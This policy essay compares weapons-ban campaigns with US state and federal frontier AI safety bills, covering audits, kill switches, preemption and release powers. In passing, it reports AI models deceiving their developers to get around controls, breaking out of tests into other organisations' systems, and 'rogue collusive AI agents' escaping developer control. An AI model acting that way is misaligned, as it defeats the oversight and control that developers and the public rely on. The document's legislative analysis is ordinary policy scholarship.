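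The first objection has some force, because a model trained only on biological data might cost a few million dollars and still help more with a pathogen than a large chatbot would. But this is an argument for a wider law, and the veto left both large and small models without one. The law Newsom signed the next year uses the same computing threshold. The most charitable reading is that he minded the narrow scope less in a weaker law, since requiring companies to publish documents doesn't imply that their models are safe.

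### From duties to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. In July 2025, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency measure based on their report's "trust, but verify" approach, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It would have been awkward for the governor to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice.

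| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No rule on release, except that large developers must follow their own frameworks |
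| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | Dropped |
| Safety plan | Written, followed and published with redactions | The same, for large developers |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
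| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The penalties show how much weaker SB 53 is than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million, which a company large enough to face all of the bill's requirements earns in less than a day.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it. Meta and OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, spoke approvingly of the new law after Newsom signed it. Their acceptance is unsurprising because the leading companies already published safety frameworks of some kind. Downs and colleagues wrote of treaties that a rule will have a good record of compliance if it requires little beyond what its members already do. Still, the law prevents a company from quietly dropping its framework when a competitor gets ahead.

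The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. It compared the California bill with similar ones in New York and Michigan, all of which would make major developers publish safety protocols.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, began as a stronger bill than SB 53. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, removed the ban on deploying such models, and cut the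 maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and added an oversight office.

Legislators in both states voted to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and both governors refused to accept the prohibition. A governor who can veto a bill has much the same power over its scope as a reluctant state has in a consensus forum, except that the bill's sponsors know whom they have to satisfy and can ask what it would take.

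Illinois's legislature passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. Within a few weeks of that vote, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the White House issued an order on AI security and two members of Congress released a draft national law.

### Federal preemption as the price

AI companies wanted one national rule instead of several state ones, but for a long time nobody in Congress offered much in return. In June 2025, a Senate committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the committee worried that the proposal broke Senate budget rules, so it rewrote it to make compliance a condition of federal broadband money. States would have given up their laws without getting a federal safety rule. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

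In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. It would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that would write voluntary standards, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. In exchange, state laws on the development of frontier models would have lapsed for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the draft could override all three state frontier laws, but not state rules on how people use AI after its release or state laws that apply to everyone.

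Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a test for this exchange, which is that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (quoted by ArcaMax). The draft's definitions meet that test only in part. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws count some incidents only if someone has been hurt, whereas the draft did not require actual harm. That would have closed the gap in SB 53 that lets a company keep the theft of a model's weights secret. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, which the state laws cover.

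*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) concluded that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. Besides definitions, states would have lost three years in which to pass something stronger, at a time when the technology was changing quickly.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a reworked version of the frontier chapter, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would override state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Policy Gradients, which welcomed the bill, presents this limit as an answer to criticism of the June draft.

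The preemption was narrower but still covered most of what SB 53 does. In return, the federal government would have gained more power than any state had. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model's development or deployment.

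The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an auditor judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. If a company expects $100 billion in benefits from a model that has a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. A test of "unreasonable risk", like the one in SB 1047, would give a court more room to say that nobody should take a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster.

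The computing threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. As training methods improve, more of the capable models will fall below the threshold. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 would therefore apply more strongly to this bill each year, whereas SB 53's definitions at least get an annual review.

A developer has to publish a framework only if it took in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This covers a company that spends heavily but earns fairly little, which SB 53 might treat as small. But a company that spends $5 billion on a secret model and sells nothing would not have to publish one, unless it belongs to a larger group with revenue of its own.

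The July text also reversed one of the June draft's improvements by counting a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that helped a hundred separate criminals kill one person each would not meet that test. However, the bill restored deception by a model to the list of incidents and kept the rule that the theft of weights counts even if no one is hurt.

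#### Who checks the auditors

Supporters of licensed auditors argue that no legislature can write technical rules fast enough. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, said that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than trying to write perfect rules and keep them fixed, which he said would not work (quoted by Capitol Releases).

Competition is also the obvious weakness, since companies can choose a lenient auditor. To counter this, the bill requires the under secretary to provide for revoking an auditor's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Auditors therefore have reason to report faults. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills, reports that auditors would be immune from most of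 them, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). California had dropped a similar requirement after the veto of SB 1047. By October, the Republican chairman of the responsible House committee also supported a kill switch.

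*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### The coalition's minimum conditions

On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, Stan described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state laws.

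Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, while the text was still open. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, set three conditions that any federal framework had to meet:

1. The government, not the companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent evaluation must be compulsory, and must cover models before internal as well as public deployment.
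3. Federal law must be a floor, so that states can add stronger rules.

The signatories included consumer groups (Consumer Reports, Public Citizen), groups concerned with elections and government (Common Cause, Issue One), the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, and organisations founded to deal with AI risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Bores signed as an individual, as did Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Both organisations are known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone.

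The letter's signatories didn't ask for a pause, a licence for each model, limits on how fast capabilities grow or liability for developers, although several of them wanted one or more of these. They mentioned whistleblower protection and child safety only as other subjects that deserve attention. By asking for a minimum, such varied signatories could agree on three points without giving up their larger demands, and they could later reject a bill without having to agree on what should replace it.

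The July FRONTIER Act would have failed the third condition, because it replaced state rules on audits, incidents and disclosure. It would have only partly met the first, because the government would set requirements for the companies' frameworks but each auditor would propose its own benchmarks for acceptable risk.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a discussion draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain "a robust security program", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). The draft included all of these requirements, but critics found three serious problems with it. The most detailed account is *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*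 (Hashim, 2026), an opinion piece in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

Anthropic's draft required outside evaluators but set no standards or licensing requirements for them, so an evaluator could certify itself. Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the June draft over preemption, expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act relied on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this.

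Blocking a model would also have been hard. The draft required the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court had to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not direct the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge with no technical staff would have had to decide, perhaps within days, between a government department and the company that knew the model best.

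The third problem was that the draft would have preempted the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

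The case for requiring a judge's approval is stronger than the critics allowed. The Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, as Hashim acknowledges, and an official who can stop a model without a court's approval can also use that power to punish a company or favour its rival. Requiring approval is an ordinary protection against this. But a law could instead let a court quickly review an emergency order after it is issued, which would protect the company without leaving the model in use during the review. The draft's one-sided list of harms is harder to defend than the court requirement.

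Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research, where it improved on the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The company conceded less on evaluators and the courts, though Cimino suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

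### Three proposals in December

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Within a month, members of Congress had put forward three proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, then a discussion draft. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals.

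The table relies on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which clearly favours strong regulation but is specific about how the bills' texts differ.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | A licensing system | Binding standards set by the government |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
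| Power to block | Yes | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No direct limit | No direct limit | CAISI could require them |
| Preemption of stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Hashim and colleagues also single out the SAFE AI Act for its approach to liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task, the hospital could presumably sue the developer even though nobody had told the agent to do it. The proposal would go further than SB 1047, which had moved towards liability before SB 53 moved away from it, because the harm would not have to be catastrophic.

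The limits on growth are new. CAISI could make companies specify, and keep to, "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into a model. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. A bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in September, tried to cover the same research with a list of forbidden traits. The SAFE AI Act would instead let an agency set and adjust the limits. This avoids outlawing models that companies already use, but an unwilling administration could choose not to set any limits.

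The Act's slow start may be its most damaging concession. Apart from the emergency powers, most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators would arrive around July 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the under secretary 180 days to write the main regulations and large developers a year to publish their frameworks. Some delay is hard to avoid when an agency has to hire people who can test frontier models, but the companies could release several generations of models in the meantime.

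Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said in the same release that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Respect for states' authority gives a Republican a reason to reject preemption regardless of her view of AI, and it may be the easiest part of the coalition's demand to sell in her party.

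### A dangerous capability before release

Suppose a company has $6 billion in annual revenue and has spent $12 billion on AI development over the past three years. Its newest model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $200 million to train. A week before release, the company's testers find that the model can guide someone with little training through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. Safeguards block most requests for this help, but the testers can get around them in an afternoon.

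| Text | Can the company release the model? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | The attorney general, through a court |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Much the same | Much the same |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Yes, if its own framework allows it | Nobody directly, though the state can fine it for breaking its framework |
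| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, unless the government intervenes | The Commerce Department, by suspending the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, unless a court intervenes | A federal judge, if the department proves its case |
| MONITOR Act | Only with approval | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Only if the model meets federal standards | The Commerce Secretary |

SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework. If the company promised there not to release a model with this ability until the safeguards are reliable, it has to wait. If it promised only to "consider" the result, it can publish a summary of its risk assessment, with sensitive details redacted, and release the model. The company doesn't have to report the discovery as an incident, because a dangerous ability found in a test hasn't yet harmed anyone.

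Such a finding is not an incident under the July FRONTIER Act either, since the model hasn't escaped, deceived its developer or been stolen. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. A licensed auditor would assess this company, because over three years it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. But the department might not learn about the problem in time if the auditor's next visit came after the release.

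Many companies would delay this model under any of these laws, if only because not delaying could ruin them. The differences between the laws matter most for a company that thinks a competitor is a month behind. SB 53 lets that company decide whether to delay, under rules it wrote itself. The SAFE AI Act would take the decision away before the company's own staff started using the model, which matters if the danger is theft or a model that acts on its own.

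### Why the demands grew stronger

Demands for strong rules predate 2026. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action had sponsored SB 1047, and all three signed the September letter. After accepting disclosure in 2025, these groups returned to something like their 2024 position, with mandatory audits and binding rules. The narrow laws evidently didn't satisfy them. There is also no sign that those laws reduced legislators' appetite for more, although the experiments on easy climate policies might have suggested they would.

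It is less clear that the narrow laws caused the stronger demands. SB 53 had been law for more than half a year before Congress produced a serious frontier bill. For most of that time, the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The state laws probably shaped the federal bills more than they prompted them. The July FRONTIER Act uses California's computing threshold, its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and its idea of a published framework. State laws also gave Congress something to bargain with, since companies would not have made concessions in return for preemption if there had been no state laws to override.

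Bullock dates the first change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and officials who had dismissed the risks began to take them seriously. On 2 June, Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported a presidential order on voluntary reviews of advanced models. The government soon went further. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it more widely only after the administration approved in July.

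In 2024 opponents could call a power to block models unheard of. By the summer of 2026 the executive branch was already doing something similar without a statute, which made the power much easier to propose. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. In early December a White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, well before any of the bills could make them do so. But executive action doesn't explain why campaigners wanted binding standards that the administration had not adopted, or why they refused to trade away state laws.

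The summer's incidents fit that change better. The FRONTIER Act, which still included some preemption, dates from 23 July. Over the following weeks, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. By 13 September, Schiff (2026) was writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* about developers who had lost control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Three days later, the coalition opened its letter with the same incidents and with whistleblowers' accounts, and used them to argue that voluntary transparency had failed. In November, Jacobs and Beyer gave the incidents as a reason for their bill.

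People who already wanted a law had good reason to cite the incidents, so these statements are weaker evidence than the dates. Steinhauser's group had also rejected preemption in June, before the incidents became public, and the sponsors had narrowed it in July. The incidents strengthened a position some campaigners already held and brought them allies who might not otherwise have signed.

The September letter came before the election, so the result cannot explain it, though people could already anticipate that result. On 9 October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described Democrats announcing rival proposals in the expectation of winning Congress, and worrying that Republicans would pass their own bill before losing control. The result probably mattered most for preemption. In July Trahan needed Obernolte's support, and preemption was part of what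 he wanted. By December her party was about to control both chambers, and her revised bill did not preempt stronger state laws.

The timing therefore suggests that campaigners asked for binding standards mainly because of the incidents, and that the December bills no longer offered preemption in return mainly because of the election. Neither explanation helps much in predicting what can pass, since a sponsor can put almost anything in a bill that hasn't had a vote, and President Trump can veto whatever reaches him. If he objects, the sponsors will face the choice Wiener faced in 2025, and preemption is the concession the companies are most likely to ask for.

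## The campaigns compared

The table compares the five campaigns. The state uptake column counts national governments for weapons but American states and legislators for AI, so those entries are not directly comparable. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* (Brem and Rutherford 2001), which compares the landmine and small arms campaigns, is the source of the figure for the landmine coalition in 1999.

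| Campaign | First demand | Final or current demand | Change in scope | Coalition | State uptake | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1992: end the use, production, trade and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines | 1997: the same, without exceptions | Object, strength and duration: same. Exceptions: refused more firmly | 6 groups in 1992, more than 1,300 in 1999 | 122 signatures in 1997, 162 members in 2026 | Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off |
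| Cluster munitions | 2003: a halt until the humanitarian problems are resolved | 2008: a ban without exceptions | Object: narrower in early 2007, then wide again. Strength: up. Duration: from conditional to permanent. Exceptions: refused in public, some accepted in the talks | Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and others, several from the landmine campaign | 111 members in March 2025 | Joint operations with allies that use the weapons |
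| Killer robots | 2013: a ban on fully autonomous weapons | 2024: bans on some weapons that pick targets from sensor data, duties for the rest | Object: wider. Strength: lower for most weapons covered. Duration: same. Exceptions: fewer needed, because the rules allow controlled weapons | About 30 groups in 2013, more than 300 now | 163 votes for talks on an "instrument"; no treaty | In the draft, software that proposes targets for a person to approve |
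| AI pause | 2023: a six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | 2025: a prohibition on superintelligence; a 2026 bill adds a pause | Object: narrower, then wider in the bill. Strength: up. Duration: from months to indefinite. Exceptions: none stated | 30,000 signatures in 2023, more than 100,000 for the 2025 statement | American and British bills; no law | Systems just short of superintelligence |
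| Frontier AI rules | 2024: no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | 2026: binding standards, independent evaluation, no override of stronger state laws | Object: much the same. Strength: down in 2025, up in 2026. Duration: same. Exceptions: smaller developers escape most duties in SB 53 | 3 sponsors in 2024, 20 organisations on the 2026 letter | Laws in three American states | Companies write the frameworks they must follow |

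### Does a narrower object win more states?

The landmine campaign is the best evidence for this claim. It left out anti-vehicle mines, which many friendly governments wanted to keep, and its treaty has more members than any other in the table. The cluster munitions treaty also supports the claim, since Germany, France and Sweden joined after securing an exclusion for their sensor-guided weapons.

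The killer robots campaign doesn't fit the pattern of wider bans winning less support. It considerably widened the range of weapons it targeted, yet its count of supportive governments rose from 30 in 2020 to 98 in 2026. The earlier count included only governments that wanted a ban, while the later one included those that wanted any binding instrument, so softening the rule may have gained more support than widening the range lost. The cluster munitions ban also fits poorly, because it has about 50 fewer members than the ban on anti-personnel mines even though cluster munitions are hardly a wider class of weapon.

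The AI cases offer little evidence on the claim. Campaigners narrowed their target between 2023 and 2025 and collected three times as many signatures, but the signatories were individuals, not governments. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same computing threshold, so comparing them can't test the claim.

A campaign's choice of what to exclude seems to matter more than how much it excludes. Leaving anti-vehicle mines out of the landmine treaty helped win over wavering governments because they owned such mines. Excluding a weapon nobody wanted would have narrowed the treaty just as much without gaining any support.

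### Does a weaker rule win more states?

The California bills are the clearest comparison, because the same governor vetoed the strong one and signed the weak one. New York's governor also insisted on a weaker text. The weaker demand also drew more support in the talks on autonomous weapons, as 163 governments voted for negotiations on an unspecified instrument but only 50 called for a strict mandate.

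Landmines are the main exception. The 1996 protocol is much weaker than the 1997 ban, yet fewer states had accepted it by July 2023 (106, compared with more than 160 for the ban), partly because only members of the CCW can accept it. But the protocol binds China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, which have some of the largest armies and have not joined the ban. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) draws on the protocol to argue for regulating those weapons instead of banning them, which makes most sense if binding the largest armies matters most.

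A weaker rule can fail too. In 2011, supporters of the ban on cluster munitions blocked a softer protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The claim that weaker rules are easier to win holds up well when a single governor has to accept or reject a text, but less well when supporters of a stronger rule have another forum to use.

### Do later agreements close the gaps?

Governments later closed some gaps. In 1996 they extended the 1980 mine rules to civil wars, and the 1997 treaty dropped the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Several federal bills from 2026 would close gaps in SB 53, though none has passed.

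Other gaps stayed open or grew. The CCW talks on anti-vehicle mines failed in 2006, and members of the Mine Ban Treaty have never settled whether it covers mines with tilt rods. Canada's parliament widened the cluster munitions treaty's clause on joint operations. The killer robots and AI pause campaigns have not won a first agreement that could later be repaired.

Supporters of a ban dropped the word "primarily" by writing a new treaty in a forum where the word's defenders could no longer block them. Governments that did not join that treaty kept the old wording. Members of the two finished bans have not amended either text to remove an exclusion.

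### Blinding lasers: a narrow ban by consensus

On 13 October 1995 the members of the CCW banned blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used to blind soldiers in battle. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how they agreed on the ban. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer for the ICRC, which had led the push for a ban, and she attended the talks.

The ICRC first proposed banning blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments refused to ban blinding weapons without naming a type, so the protocol covers only lasers. Article 1 applies to lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is one of several functions. France had taken "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded delegates to state the broader American reading explicitly, so a government can't exempt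 a blinding laser by giving it another function. Seven months later, governments in the same forum used "primarily" in the mine protocol.

The protocol's ban is narrow in other ways too. It doesn't cover lasers that only dazzle, or lasers that burn people to death, and Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* discusses the second omission as an anomaly. The protocol defines serious disability as eyesight worse than 20/200, meaning a person can't see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale, which measures blurring, suits cataracts better than the holes a laser burns in the retina. A few governments insisted on a number anyway, so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule.

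The protocol bars states from using or transferring blinding lasers but lets them make and store them. Ten governments wanted to ban production too, but four objected that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. For other military lasers, such as range-finders, armies need only take feasible precautions against blinding people. The protocol also does not cover incidental blindness from lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars does nothing to the binoculars but blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental, though a government that wanted to use the weapon might claim otherwise.

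The United States still opposed any protocol in January 1995. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate, Michael Matheson, who said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, and an American company was ready to produce a rifle-mounted one that could blind at up to a kilometre. Governments that had treated the subject as science fiction began to take it seriously. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon, and on 1 September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind. Much of Article 1 follows the wording of that announcement, so the protocol banned roughly what its most powerful opponent had already decided to give up.

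By April 2018 the protocol had 109 members, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. That is fewer than the Mine Ban Treaty has, but the narrow ban brought in the major powers, including China, Russia and the United States. In 2001 the CCW's members closed one gap by extending the convention and its existing protocols to civil wars, for states that accept the change, but they have never banned production of blinding lasers. The lack of a production ban seems to have done little harm because nobody has wanted what it permits. No state had used the weapon in armed conflict by the time *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reviewed the ban.

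The same conference failed to agree on mines, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Both sets of talks took place in Vienna under the consensus rule, so the rule alone can't explain why only one succeeded. A more likely reason is that armies already relied on mines, but hardly any had blinding lasers.

### Small arms: a wide object and a voluntary result

Small arms and light weapons range from pistols to missiles that a soldier can carry. In May 1999 campaigners launched the International Action Network on Small Arms, modelled on the landmine campaign, to prevent the spread and unlawful use of all of them. Brem and Rutherford quote a critic who thought its approach covered "virtually everything that comes under the umbrella of human security". The organisers had decided they needed a network of campaigns instead of a single one.

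In July 2001, 189 countries agreed on a UN programme of action against small-arms trafficking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *189 Nations OK Weakened Plan Against Small-Arms Trafficking*. The programme is not legally binding and deals mainly with illicit trade. During the talks, Human Rights Watch (2001) complained that delegates were blaming shadowy gunrunners while neglecting governments' own role in supplying weapons.

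Small Arms Survey (2002), a yearbook, describes the drafting. The United States and the European Union proposed definitions limited to military weapons, while India, Sri Lanka and some African states wanted to cover ammunition and explosives. Delegates left out a definition, reasoning that a political document didn't need a precise one. China and others kept out any mention of human rights violations. On the last night only two paragraphs remained in dispute, one on civilian ownership and one on supplying arms only to governments. The United States wanted both removed. African states resisted until about six in the morning, then agreed in return for a statement by the conference president regretting their removal.

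Several delegations had offered to limit the paragraph on civilians to fully automatic weapons, but the United States, whose consent they needed, rejected the narrower version as well. The programme does support the claim about weaker rules, since more states accepted it than have joined any treaty in the table. However, accepting a voluntary plan is much easier than ratifying a treaty.

The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, still considered the programme an essential step towards international norms. Later events give this view some support. Governments agreed on a voluntary instrument for tracing weapons in 2005. But the 2006 review conference produced no outcome document, although 115 governments had backed stronger controls on transfers, according to CRIN's *UN arms talks meltdown*. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States again refused to accept any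 reference to civilian possession. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a binding Arms Trade Treaty, which requires members to assess the risks of their arms exports. As with landmines, supporters then closed part of the gap by leaving the consensus process, taking the treaty to the General Assembly and winning a vote there.

### What else differed

Scope was only one of many differences between these cases. The entries below are rough judgements.

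| Case | Military or commercial value | Visible victims | Ease of defining and counting | Forum | Could the main holders stay outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Low for most armies, higher on some borders | Many | Fairly easy, except for some anti-vehicle mines | Willing states | Yes, and several did |
| Cluster munitions | Moderate | Many | Easy once the treaty set numbers | Willing states | Yes, and several did |
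| Blinding lasers | Low | None yet | Fairly easy | CCW, by consensus | Yes, but they joined |
| Small arms | High for armies, police and sellers | Very many | Hard | UN conference, by consensus | They took part and could block the text |
| Killer robots | High | Few that anyone can identify | Hard, because autonomy is partly software | CCW, by consensus | Yes, and they can also block the text |
| AI pause | Very high | None from superintelligence | Easy for computing power, hard for superintelligence | Legislatures | Foreign developers could |
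| Frontier AI rules | Very high | Few from catastrophic risks | Easy for computing power, hard for risk | Legislatures | Foreign developers could, in part |

Visible victims only partly explain why some campaigns succeed. Small arms kill far more people than mines do, but the campaign against small arms won only a voluntary programme. Blinding lasers were banned even though they had no victims. To illustrate the harm, the ICRC used a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

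A weapon's military value matches the results better. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, thought campaigners were most likely to secure bans on weapons that harm civilians and have "a dubious military utility". Mines and blinding lasers fit that description, but rifles don't, and no campaign could realistically ask every army and police force to give them up. The gun trade also had defenders that mines lacked. Brem and Rutherford list exporting countries and gun lobbies among the opponents of small arms control, and Small Arms Survey notes that importing countries in the global South guarded their right to buy weapons. However, countries can change their minds about a weapon's military value, as the five that left the Mine Ban Treaty did.

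Campaigners had limited control over where their issue was negotiated. After the landmine treaty, UN officials and some governments worked to keep small arms inside the UN system because they feared losing another issue. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns on mines and cluster munitions left the CCW after one failed review conference each, while the killer robots campaign stayed through two. The third was held in November 2026.

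Crootof combined her own historical study with another scholar's and listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. One is a clear, narrow scope. Others include the weapon's low effectiveness, the availability of substitutes and the ability to detect violations. She thought public campaigning was the only condition that clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

She was answering Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presented the laser protocol as a model for banning killer robots. Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this difference made a ban more urgent. That may be true, but it doesn't make governments more willing to accept a ban. Its better argument is that advanced armies backed the laser ban partly because they expected to lose their lead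 as the weapons spread. The same reasoning could apply to cheap autonomous drones.

### When the main producers stay outside

Most of the harm from a mine falls on people near where it was laid. A country that clears its fields and destroys its stock makes its own people safer, even if factories elsewhere keep producing. The harm is also roughly proportional to the number of mines, so if ten countries cause equal numbers of casualties and nine of them stop, casualties fall by about nine-tenths. Each new member also shrinks the market for the remaining producers. Joining is a worse deal for a country that borders one of those producers, because it gives up a weapon its neighbour may use.

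Some harms from AI are local in the same way, and a state that makes companies protect children from chatbots can benefit regardless of what other states do. The risk of a worldwide catastrophe is not local. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%. If four of them stopped, it would fall to 10%, so a partial limit would be well worth having.

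But suppose the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a certain kind of system, and all five would build it within a year or two of one another. If four stop, the fifth still builds it, so stopping at best delays the danger. If the four were the most careful developers, stopping may make the outcome worse. The forecast for Anthropic's six-week delay is based on a situation closer to this race, though in that case only one developer slowed down.

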